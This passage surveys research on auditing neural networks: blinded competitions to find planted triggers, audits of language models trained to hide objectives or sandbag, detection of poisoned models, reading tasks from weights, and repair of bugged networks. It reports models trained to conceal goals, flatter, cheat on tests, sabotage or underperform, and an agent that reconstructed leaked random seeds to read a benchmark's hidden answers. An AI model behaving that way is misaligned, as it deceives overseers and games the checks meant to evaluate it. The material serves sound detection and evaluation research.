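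Casper and colleagues reduced this help by choosing wrong options with similar colours or meanings. They also warned that a multiple-choice test can make a failed method look successful. One method, TABOR, produced pictures that were essentially noise, but people who have to choose an answer will pick whichever option the noise resembles slightly more than the others.

The researchers also gave each method hints by specifying which of the 1,000 classes to examine and, where a trigger worked on only one class, which class that was. Without this information, an investigator would have to consider 999,000 pairs of classes. The researchers also adapted TABOR to the style triggers by letting it change the whole image, which requires knowing what type of trigger to expect.

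### Four triggers without a list

The same network contained four more triggers, which the researchers kept secret. Finding them was the second task of a competition that ran from September 2023 to March 2024. Casper announced that entrants could use any method but would get only the network and the class that each trigger produces. According to MIT CSAIL, which hosted the competition's website, each entrant had one guess per trigger. Entrants also knew that all four triggers were natural features, so they could ignore patches and styles.

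Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, published the guesses:

| Entry | "Lawn mower" | "Drum" | "Coho salmon" | "Punching bag" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True trigger* | *spoon* | *carrot* | *chair* | *potted plant* | |
| Yun and colleagues | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot | 4 |
| Nicolson | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant | 4 |
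| Moore and colleagues | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| Nguyen | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves | 1 |

Nguyen used SNAFUE, and the wrong guesses illustrate a common difficulty. A search for what makes a network answer "punching bag" may well return boxing gloves, which are real evidence for a punching bag. The investigator needs a way to filter out such legitimate associations so that only those the network should not have learned remain.

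Both perfect entries compared the network with one that had no triggers. Yun and colleagues trained an image generator to draw patches that make the network predict the chosen class, and penalized patches that resembled the class itself. They then looked for classes that the altered network confused with the chosen class but an ordinary network did not, because a trigger tends to make classes that look like it easier to confuse with the chosen class.

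Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, is a version of TCAV, the concept-based test that Adebayo and colleagues had found unable to reveal unknown signals. TextCAVs needs only a word for each concept, not example images, because a small linear model translates the word's representation in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, into the classifier's own activations. Nicolson asked a language model for words related to each ImageNet class, measured how strongly each word's direction $v_c$ pushes the network towards class $k$, and ranked the words by the difference between the two networks:

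$$\bigl(\nabla_h f_k \cdot v_c\bigr)_{\text{altered}} - \bigl(\nabla_h f_k \cdot v_c\bigr)_{\text{ordinary}} .$$

A carrot should have no effect on "drum" in an ordinary network, so any effect it does have stands out in the difference. Nobody has to suspect carrots beforehand, but the language model's list must include "carrot" or something close to it.

Moore and colleagues generated a rough trigger, used CLIP to describe it in words, and redrew it with an image generator. Tagade and Rumbelow optimised pixels directly, assuming as little as possible about photographs. Their pictures tended to show the ordinary features of the class more strongly than the trigger.

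The entrants got fifteen of the twenty guesses right, or 75%, compared with 49% for survey participants who chose from a list of options. The two results are hard to compare directly because the entrants were specialists who had months, while the survey participants saw ten pictures. The entrants could also test a suspicion by showing the network photographs of spoons and counting how often it answered "lawn mower". With only four triggers, all of the same type, one lucky or unlucky guess changes a score by 25 percentage points.

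In the competition's other task, survey participants again chose among eight options for each of the original twelve triggers. Yun and colleagues set a new record, while Nicolson came third of four. Lists of words may be less useful to people without expertise, or may be poorly suited to patches and textures.

### A language model with a hidden objective

Researchers have used language models for the most demanding blinded tests, in which the investigators don't know what kind of fault to look for. These tests are relevant here even though language models write text instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes as a classifier does.

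In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to please the reward models that score answers during training, and not to admit it. They then ran an auditing game in which three of four blinded teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams' techniques included inspecting sparse autoencoder features.

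Human teams can't play the same game twice, so researchers later gave it to AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea. When another program ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Just four independent runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.87^4$), so either the runs tended to fail together or the right answer was often lost among the wrong ones.

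Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were key to winning. Access to the training data gives an auditor very strong prior knowledge, since the data may describe the objective outright. A developer auditing its own model has this access, but an outsider usually doesn't. The researchers also tested their agents on the same game they used to develop them, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

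### Which tools help an investigator

AuditBench extends the game to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is more lenient than the single guess allowed in the image competition.

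| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write a user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
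| A tool that pushes the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the network's internals. They may work partly because a model made to write freely tends to reproduce its training data. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When an agent used a tool that made this model write a user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, while agents without an extra tool rarely found it.

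Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by between three and four points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but agents using them found one model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 without them.

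Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. They had no list of possible answers to choose from, so they had to form a hypothesis from the features, which is much harder.

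### Hidden rules with yes-or-no answers

The models in one benchmark, *Pando*, are much closer to classifiers. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. For example, a model might be given ten named fields about a car, such as its colour and horsepower, and decide whether to buy it using a rule that depends on only one to four of them. An AI agent saw ten questions with the model's answers and had to predict its answers to other questions.

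The researchers also controlled what the models say about themselves. Some learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation at all. This matters because an agent with an internal tool may succeed only because the model's own words already gave the rule away. Let $Y$ be the model's answer to a new question $X$, $D$ the ten observed answers, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. Zhong and colleagues proved that the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

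$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ that the other three do not. If the explanation already determines the answer, no tool can improve on it.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
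| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching scores each field by how much it affects the answer, much as a heatmap scores pixels. It and a simpler method of the same kind were the only internal tools that reliably helped. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% for the other tools compared, excluding the simpler method. Those tools' scores mostly reflect which field is being scored, or nothing useful.

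Heatmaps of photographs had done much worse at revealing unknown shortcuts, probably because someone reading a heatmap first has to work out what the bright pixels represent, whereas the agent in Pando receives ten named scores and so again has a list of candidates.

### False alarms

In most of these tests there is always something to find, and investigators who know this can keep looking until they find it. A real auditor must also be able to conclude that a model is sound. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, mixed harmless models with ones that deliberately underperform, and the investigators classified only one of five correctly at first and two of five with more access. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models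 trained to sabotage and flagged neither of two harmless ones, though the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

### Planted and natural faults

All these tests use planted faults, which may differ from natural ones. Casper and colleagues raised this objection to their own benchmark. Networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real bug.

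There is now good evidence that the planting method matters for language models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to read the quirk from the models' activations. Their tools included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

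The oracles revealed the quirk 41% of the time on average, but only 16% of the time in models that learned it solely by imitating the outputs of another model with the quirk. The rate was about 11% when the researchers worked the quirk into the original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. The tools also did best when they could compare a model with a version without the quirk, as the two perfect entries in the image competition had done. Developers often have such a version of their own models, but there may be no natural one for a fault present from the start.

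Crude planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that training had damaged their general abilities. They retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method. The more a model's abilities improved, the more the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words, helped to recover the rule. This is a correlation, and the logit lens is the only one of the nine tools they tried for which they highlight a significant link. Still, some of the failures in Pando may be due to damaged models rather than weak tools.

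A malicious developer could make a fault harder to find than an accidental one. Taylor and colleagues give this as a limitation of their game, in which one team trained the models specifically to defeat the other. So planted faults aren't consistently easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied natural behaviour directly, with less encouraging results. They collected odd responses that language models gave to real users' requests. In one case, Gemma-3-27B said that a random-number function returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the mistake from 26 of 30 responses to one of 30. An AI agent then had to predict, from the original conversation, which edits would change a model's behaviour. Activation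 oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in words had all helped with planted behaviours, but none improved these predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a planted quirk adds something foreign to the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the conversation. The tools' outputs typically included both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever the connection between them. The tool that describes activations in words explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the tools, because predicting the effect of a given edit is a different task from discovering an unknown objective.

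In a blinded test with planted faults, the organisers know exactly which causes the investigators missed. Experiments with edited requests can't reveal a missed cause, because they can confirm or reject only a cause that somebody has thought of. These experiments do have known outcomes, since the behaviour either changes or it doesn't. This slightly weakens the usual defence of planted faults, which is that only they come with a known answer.

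Zhong and colleagues add that a tool's failure to find a planted fault is informative even if the fault is unrealistic. If a tool can't find a simple rule in a small model, it is unlikely to find a subtler one in a larger model. This argument is sound as long as the planting hasn't damaged the model in a way that hinders the tool. It doesn't extend to successes, so a result such as Nicolson's four correct triggers is weaker evidence about natural faults than a failure would be. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on the same fault planted in several ways. None of the image triggers allow this, because they all came from altered or relabelled training images.

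## Working out a network's task from its weights alone

In February 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle consisting of a neural network and all its weights. The network reads a piece of text and outputs a number, which is 0 for almost every text. Solvers got one example input, "vegetable dog", and a suggestion to start with the last two layers. Nobody told them what the network was for, so they could inspect everything inside it but knew almost nothing about its data or task.

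### A hand-built network that outputs 0

In 2026 Jane Street described how Alex, a final-year university student, solved the puzzle. He noticed that every weight was a whole number. Training almost never produces that, so somebody must have built the network by hand to carry out a specific computation.

The last two layers turned out to be an equality check. They compare 16 whole numbers with 16 fixed ones stored in the biases. For each number $v$ and its fixed counterpart $x$, they calculate

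$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v - x - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v - x + 1).$$

If $v$ equals $x$, the first two terms are 0 and the third is 1. If $v$ is larger by $d$, the sum is $(d-1) - 2d + (d+1) = 0$. If $v$ is smaller, all three terms are 0. The final unit adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it is positive only when all 16 numbers match.

Feature visualisation also fails on this design because it relies on a nonzero gradient. The sum is exactly 0 unless $v$ is within 1 of $x$, so small changes to the input nearly always leave the output unchanged.

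Alex now knew which 16 numbers the rest of the network had to produce, but not which text would produce them. He rewrote the network as a system of equations and inequalities over whole numbers and gave it to a solver, which ran without finishing. He then looked for units he could remove safely. In around 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the units only copied a value from the layer before. Other units had the same inputs as a neighbour, or a ReLU that could never receive a negative number. Merging these units reduced the problem from about two million units to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

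Next he worked out the smallest and largest value each unit could take. Many units could only be 0 or 1, so he switched to a SAT solver, which handles true-or-false variables. In a day it cut 200,000 variables to 20,000, but then it stalled too.

Alex finally made progress by thinking about the designer. Somebody had made this network as a puzzle, so it had to be solvable, and a solver would probably have cracked random weights. Alex guessed that the core was a function chosen because it is hard to reverse. Hash functions, the best-known example, turn a text into a short number that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to trace back to the text. The layer widths repeated 32 times, which fitted a hash function that processes its input in repeated blocks. Alex fed some texts to the network, calculated several common hashes of the same texts with ordinary programs, and compared the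 results with the activations before the equality check. Only the MD5 hash matched.

Alex had spent hours looking for readable circuits and found none. Once he knew that the network computed MD5, he could match its units to the algorithm's variables. He also found a bug that produced wrong hashes for texts longer than 32 characters, and spent two days tracing it before learning that it was accidental and irrelevant to the solution.

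Understanding the mechanism didn't give Alex the input. There are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible MD5 hashes, so trying texts at random was hopeless. But the designer had left hints that the answer was two English words separated by a space, like the example. Alex had already tried all pairs of the 10,000 most common words, about 100 million texts, without success, but a longer word list contained the answer.

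Both decisive steps relied on knowledge about the designer, which is much less useful for a trained network. Nobody designs its mechanism, so guessing the developers' intentions reveals at most the task. Alex's reductions also depended on exact whole numbers, but in a trained network hardly any unit is a perfect copy of another.

### Naming a game from 17,253 weights

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that a language model can identify what a trained network does by reading its weights. They use the term "weight-space programming" for a general-purpose model directly reading, writing or editing another network's weights.

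In the main weight-reading experiment, researchers trained four small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Each network receives the state of the board and outputs a score for every possible move, so it is a classifier whose classes are moves. The researchers pasted each network's 17,253 weights into a prompt as plain text and asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, which game the network had been trained to play. Astra had to answer in a single reply without code or a calculator. It named all four games correctly, with 99% confidence for Breakout.

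Astra had a good deal of information beforehand. Willison (2026) quotes the prompt in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. It stated that the network had been trained with reinforcement learning to play a game on a grid, and it labelled the input channels, for example as "agent" or "moving objects", so Astra only had to identify the game.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the researchers had put very different experiments under one heading. His breakdown of the reading experiments looks like this:

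| What Astra had to find out | Size of the network | Python allowed? | Network run? | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which game a network plays | 17,000 | no | no | 4 of 4 |
| Which shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | no | no | 3 of 3 |
| Which language a small transformer learned, and which heads copy text | 7.2 million | yes | no | 3 of 3 |
| Which language model flatters its users | 270 million | yes | no | failed |
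| The same, with the attention patterns on up to 16 texts | 270 million | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |

Astra therefore read raw numbers only in small networks. For the language models, it wrote programs to analyse the weights, as a human researcher would, and for the largest one it also had to see how the network responded to text. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praised the release of complete logs but pointed out that some of the results rest on three or four correct answers on toy problems. Luck still does not plausibly explain four correct games out of four, since Astra had no list to choose from. It is less clear which information in the weights Astra used.

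### The first layer as a picture

The board has 10 × 10 cells and five channels, which makes 500 inputs. Each one connects to 32 units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights, or 93%, belong to the first layer. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that a few lines of Python turn them into a picture. For channel $c$ and cell $p$, he calculated the overall size of the outgoing weights:

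$$H_{c,p} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{32} W_{j,(c,p)}^2} .$$

In a heatmap of these values for each channel, the agent in Breakout appears as a line along the bottom of the board, and Pac-Man's maze is clearly visible. Goedecke thought most people could identify at least three of the games from the pictures.

During training, the gradient for the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$ is a multiple of the input's value $x_i$. If an input represents a kind of object that never appears in a particular cell, $x_i$ is always 0 and the weight keeps its small starting value. The first layer therefore becomes a rough record of where each kind of object appeared during training. An investigator who has only the weights can still learn something about the data, at least when the inputs are labelled and correspond to fixed places.

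Astra had to see this picture in a long list of numbers without plotting anything. *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) reports that it can do similar things with ordinary images. Eam and Skye gave Astra the colour values of a picture of a playing card as a plain list, without the width or height, and it correctly guessed the jack of spades. It guessed right again when they changed the width from 100 to 94 pixels. In Takehi and colleagues' experiment, Astra had drawn a diagram of the Pac-Man maze from the weights, so it probably read the first layer in much the same way.

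### New games and shuffled weights

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute. Over three runs per network, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer's matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, which shows that their earlier answers depended on the weights and were not just guesses at popular games.

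Weaker models relied more on guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. Qwen3.8-27B was right in only 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights. Willison had seen it name three of the games on his laptop, but at the rates Goworek and colleagues measured for those games, three successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

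Shuffling destroys the whole picture, so it can't show whether a model reads anything beyond the picture. To test that, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games, two of which they had invented. They kept the same grid, channel labels and prompt, and asked Astra about each network three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed | Names it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid falls onto a patrolling spaceship while dodging its bullets | a target on the bottom row, reached by moving down past moving hazards | that the ship fires the hazards | Frogger (3 of 3) |
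| Whac-A-Mole with nine holes | the three-by-three grid of holes, some of them dangerous | that the "do nothing" action hits a mole | Whac-A-Mole (3 of 3) |
| A shooter stuck on the middle row fires up and down | the layout of the agent and its targets | that a missed shot wraps around the board | a game like Asterix (2 of 3), a two-directional shooting gallery (1 of 3) |

Some of this reading was exact. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for a shorter time, had learned to use only six of the nine holes. Astra identified those six, which it could not have inferred from knowing the game. In one run on the shooter, it reasoned that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the agent, because the agent never left its row but both actions had strong weights. It correctly suggested, with 64% confidence, that they fire shots.

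Goworek and colleagues concluded that Astra recovers the layout but mostly misses the mechanics. Some of the omissions in the table are more serious than others. An asteroid can dodge bullets without information about where they come from, so the rule that the ship fires them may not be in the network. The same gap exists between a labelling function and a mechanism. The mole-hitting action is a fairer test, because a network that plays well has to choose that action at the right moment. Astra's description had the agent collecting moles by stepping on them and treated the hitting action as one to avoid.

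### Turning written networks back into programs

Astra can also write a Breakout network from scratch. Goworek and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 and a separate session of Astra to decode one. The models received the weights, Python for analysing them and the rules of the game, but were not allowed to run the network. Each produced a short program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 board states tested. Both found two units that track the ball's direction and four that predict where it will land. They fully translated the network even when the researchers told them nothing about the game.

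That is 100% agreement with a readable mechanism, far more than anyone achieved with the trained networks. But Astra had written this network as a set of rules. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and many units worked as on-off switches. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, similarly calls networks written by language models "programs in network form". These networks, like the Jane Street network, had a designer who knew what each part was for. By contrast, networks trained on the same kind of game use nearly all of their weights, most of which are small.

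In a test closer to an audit, the researchers then trained two language models with 190 million parameters each and poisoned one so that a certain keyword would make it write gibberish. Astra knew that one of the two was poisoned, and it could open the weight files but not run any code. It picked the right model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been mixed in throughout training. When the poison was added only at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six.

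Astra never found the keyword. In the ten successful runs, it relied on a few rare symbols whose weights had been trained in the poisoned model but looked untouched in the clean one. The games left the same kind of trace, because a symbol's weights don't change if it never occurs in the input. The trace was enough to show that the two models had seen different data, but Astra took the symbols for the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had assembled from the whole vocabulary.

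In a harder version, Astra had to identify which of two small add-ons to a language model was malicious, such as one that made the model lie. Astra was right in 23 of 32 cases. When the malicious add-on acted only in response to a keyword, Astra's accuracy was no better than chance.

### Satellite photographs read as frogs

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, removed more of the clues. He trained convolutional networks with about 125,000 parameters on five image datasets and gave Opus 5.5 all the weights as text, with no tools. The prompt described the layers and called the three input channels red, green and blue, but did not name the dataset or its classes. A convolutional network's first layer also doesn't record where objects appeared, because its filters aren't tied to fixed places in the image.

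| Training images | Accuracy of the networks | Opus 5.5's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90%, 92% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 98% | MNIST digits | 80%, 85% |
| Cats and dogs | 88% | another photo collection; cats and dogs | 30%; 35% |
| Fast food | 53–58% | CIFAR-10 | 45%, 50%, 60% |
| Satellite photographs of six types of land | 99.6% | animals from CIFAR-10 | 70% |

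For the satellite network, Ahmed asked what the images showed and what each output meant instead of asking for the dataset. Opus 5.5 correctly found a feature that responds to dark green and pushes the network towards output 4, but it called that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

Ahmed describes this ability as "local arithmetic plus priors". The arithmetic was often good. The networks store a running variance for each filter, which starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at every training step. A filter whose output hardly varies therefore has a stored value of about $0.9^3 = 0.729$ after three steps. Opus 5.5 correctly inferred from values like this that a network had trained for about three steps.

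It also worked out that the Japanese characters were in shades of grey, although the prompt had described the input as colour. In a grey image all three channels are identical, so training changes their weights by the same amount and the differences between them stay as they were at the start. PyTorch, the software Ahmed used, draws these starting weights from a range of $\pm 1/\sqrt{27}$, which means no difference can exceed

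$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{27}} \approx 0.385 .$$

The largest differences in the two networks were 0.367 and 0.345, both below the limit, which suggested that the networks had been trained on grey images. But two of the fast-food networks also stayed below the limit, despite their colour images, because they had trained so little. Staying below the limit therefore doesn't prove that the images were grey, although exceeding it rules that out.

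Opus 5.5 did not try to follow the signals all the way through a network. In the sessions Ahmed quotes, it reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling those between. It could hardly have traced everything, because running the standard network on a single image takes about 2.9 million multiplications and the model could write at most 128,000 tokens per session. So Ahmed's results show what one model does when it can't do the full calculation. He also ran most of his tests only once. The study doesn't refute the results on games, where the networks are smaller and the inputs have more informative labels.

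### Reading with code

Two benchmarks allow the calculations that Ahmed's sessions lacked. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) has 42 tasks, ten of which test reading weights. In some of these, agents must identify the environment in which a small network was trained. In others, they must find which attention heads in a transformer continue repeated sequences, or use the change in a model's weights to work out what concept further training taught it. Agents could analyse the weights with Python but were not allowed to run the network. Software monitored their calculations for signs of a disguised run, and suspicious attempts scored 0 until somebody reviewed them.

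GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.928 for reading on a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5 scored 0.744, and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0.470. These scores are lower bounds because nobody had yet reviewed the suspicious attempts. The smallest Claude model scored slightly above the middle one, so small differences mean little with only ten tasks.

Marasini and colleagues reordered or rotated the units inside each network to keep agents from recognising weights they had memorised. This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the shortcut that Goedecke found. Reordering the hidden units only changes the order of the terms in the sum for $H_{c,p}$, and a rotation leaves the total length of the weights unchanged, so a game network would have exactly the same heatmap afterwards. The average for the ten tasks also combines tasks that a familiar layout might give away with tasks that require an analysis of the mechanism.

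WEBench, the benchmark from *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, has 210 tasks, most with several different networks. Astra could write code and run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train anything. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 attempts across all task types, including all 448 in which the weights alone determine the answer.

One of these tasks shows how well decoding can work. A recurrent network with about 20 units contains six hidden counters, and Astra had to work out how many steps pass before the network's outputs repeat. A counter that restarts every 8 steps and one that restarts every 9 steps are both back at the start after 72 steps. With six counters the answer could exceed $10^{13}$, but one run of the network covered only 1,024 steps. Astra read the counters' lengths from the weights and combined them using the Chinese remainder theorem.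 It solved all 20 versions of the task without running any of the networks.

As with Breakout, somebody had deliberately written these counters into the weights. Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 involved networks that had learned from data. In the reading category, it passed all 60 attempts that could be graded without real data, but only 65 of the 126 graded by how a network treats real data that Astra hadn't seen. In the failures the researchers examined, Astra had relied on a false assumption without checking it properly. It passed more often when it had run the network at least once, but the tasks differed, so running the network may not be the cause.

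### Recognising a network or decoding it

Someone who recognises a network's type can name its task and list the features such networks usually have. Decoding the network also lets them describe how it differs from others of that type. A good test therefore needs a network for which recognition and decoding give different answers.

Shuffling the weights isn't such a test, because it leaves nothing to recognise or decode. Ahmed proposes giving a model the weights and one input and asking for the exact output. That would show whether the model can trace the whole calculation, but any computer can do the calculation without explaining anything. The new games are better tests, and the six mole holes are the clearest sign that Astra read something specific to one network. However, the games mostly test whether a model can find the layout, which the labelled channels make easy.

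The best design is Ahmed's experiment with reordered classes. CIFAR-10's standard order has vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. Ahmed renumbered a trained network's outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. This doesn't change how the network classifies images, but a reader who relies on memory of the standard order will give the wrong names. Opus 5.5 grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 together, so it was reading the weights. But it then named them by the standard order, calling the automobile and truck outputs "deer" and "horse". All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. In another session, on a network with the usual order, it had stated this limit: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

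Ahmed ran the reordered test only once, without tools. One WEBench task nearly repeats it, with code. Astra had to name the shuffled outputs of a network that distinguishes 12 breeds of cats and dogs, given either three of the breed names or none. It passed only 2 of 12 attempts, but guessing doesn't explain those passes, since 12 outputs can be ordered in 479 million ways and one swapped pair was enough to fail. Astra compared the outputs' weights and matched similar ones to breeds that look alike, so it still needed to know what the breeds look like. It usually didn't check the result.

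Astra passed four of five attempts at an early version of this task. The researchers then discovered that the files contained traces of the random number generator used to create the networks. In early versions of several tasks, Astra had tried to reconstruct the generator's starting value, and in some cases it used that value to read the hidden answers. Like Alex, it had done best by working out how someone made the puzzle. After the researchers removed the leak, Astra passed none of five attempts.

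Newer models may overcome the remaining failures. The researchers gave them 30 of the WEBench attempts on which Astra had done worst. Of the 15 graded on unseen photographs, Astra had passed one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed eight, and Astra's successor, version 6.2, passed 14.

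## AI agents that locate and undo faults in a network

An agent can correctly name a network's task and still know little about how the network does it. Repair looks like a harder test, because a wrong idea about what is broken should lead to an edit that doesn't work. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) traces this test to the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who argued that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one.

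In November 2026, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues tested AI agents on weight-space programming in *Bench the Weights*, a few weeks after Takehi and colleagues had introduced the method. They collected 42 public pretrained networks with between 1 million and 230 million parameters. Thirteen are image classifiers, 17 process language, and the rest perform tasks such as recognising speech or estimating depth. An AI agent planted two or three bugs in each network, and 19 other agents, each running a different model, then tried to restore the network's performance by editing its weights.

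### Bugs that cover for each other

The bugs change at most 3% of a network's weights. They move weights, reorder them or reverse their signs, but delete nothing, so an exact repair always exists.

Each problem had to pass three tests. The changed weights had to look like normal trained weights, so that the bugs showed only when the network ran. Workarounds such as deleting the damaged part or refitting a layer had to recover less than half of the lost performance, and undoing any single bug had to recover less than 20%. Finally, the agent that planted the bugs had to repair the network almost completely using only a solver's tools and budget. It managed this for 50 of 71 candidate networks, and the researchers dropped eight of those because simple tricks could solve them.

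The paper's worked example is a small classifier of handwritten digits. Its first layer has 16 units that respond to pen strokes, and its second layer combines their outputs into votes for the ten digits. Without the example's two bugs, it labels 98% of 600 test images correctly. One bug flips the stroke patterns of six units from left to right, which alone lowers accuracy to 68%. The other sends those units' outputs to the wrong inputs of the second layer, which alone lowers accuracy to 63%.

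With both bugs in place, undoing either one recovers almost nothing. An invented unit makes it easier to see why:

| State of the network | The unit responds to | The second layer counts this as evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Original | a stroke leaning right | 7 |
| Both bugs | a stroke leaning left | 0 |
| Only the rerouting undone | a stroke leaning left | 7 |
| Only the mirroring undone | a stroke leaning right | 0 |

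Applying only one of the two fixes still leaves the network counting a stroke towards the wrong digit. The faults are hard to see in the weights, because a mirrored stroke looks like any other stroke and the second layer holds its original numbers in a different order. Refitting the second layer on 50 labelled images recovers about a third of the loss.

A solver can undo the rerouting by putting the second layer's inputs back in order, or by reordering the first-layer units to match. The two repaired networks have different weights but compute the same function, so Faro and colleagues score the repaired network's performance rather than whether each weight has its old value.

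### Four ways of looking at a broken network

Each agent had 25 minutes and 50 forward passes. Each pass could run the network on up to 1,024 examples and record the activations in any layer. The agent could write its own analysis code and change up to 3% of the parameters, but it could not use gradients or train the network in any other way.

The agents mostly combined four methods. They inspected the weights and compared similar layers, and they ran inputs to find where the activations stopped looking normal. They also used bypass tests, a form of ablation, switching a component off or routing the signal around it to see whether the bug was in that component. Finally, they used paired checks, running the network on the same examples before and after an edit.

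Measuring accuracy on the same examples before and after an edit matters because many useful gains are small. Suppose a network is right about half the time, and an edit corrects 12 of 1,000 predictions and spoils 2, for a gain of one percentage point. If the agent used different examples before and after the edit, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, too large to detect the gain. With the same examples, only the 14 predictions that changed contribute to the standard error, which falls to about 0.4 points.

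The four highest-scoring models devoted at least 14% of their stated hypotheses to bypass tests and paired checks. Testing wasn't enough on its own, since GPT-6 Luna tested just as often but recovered only about 10% of the lost performance.

### How much they recovered

Recovery is the share of the lost performance that a repair wins back on examples the agent has not seen:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{modified}}{\text{original} - \text{modified}} .$$

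If the bugs lower a classifier's accuracy from 71% to 12% and an agent brings it back to 49%, the recovery is (49 − 12) / (71 − 12), or 63%. Faro and colleagues count a problem as solved if the recovery is at least 75%.

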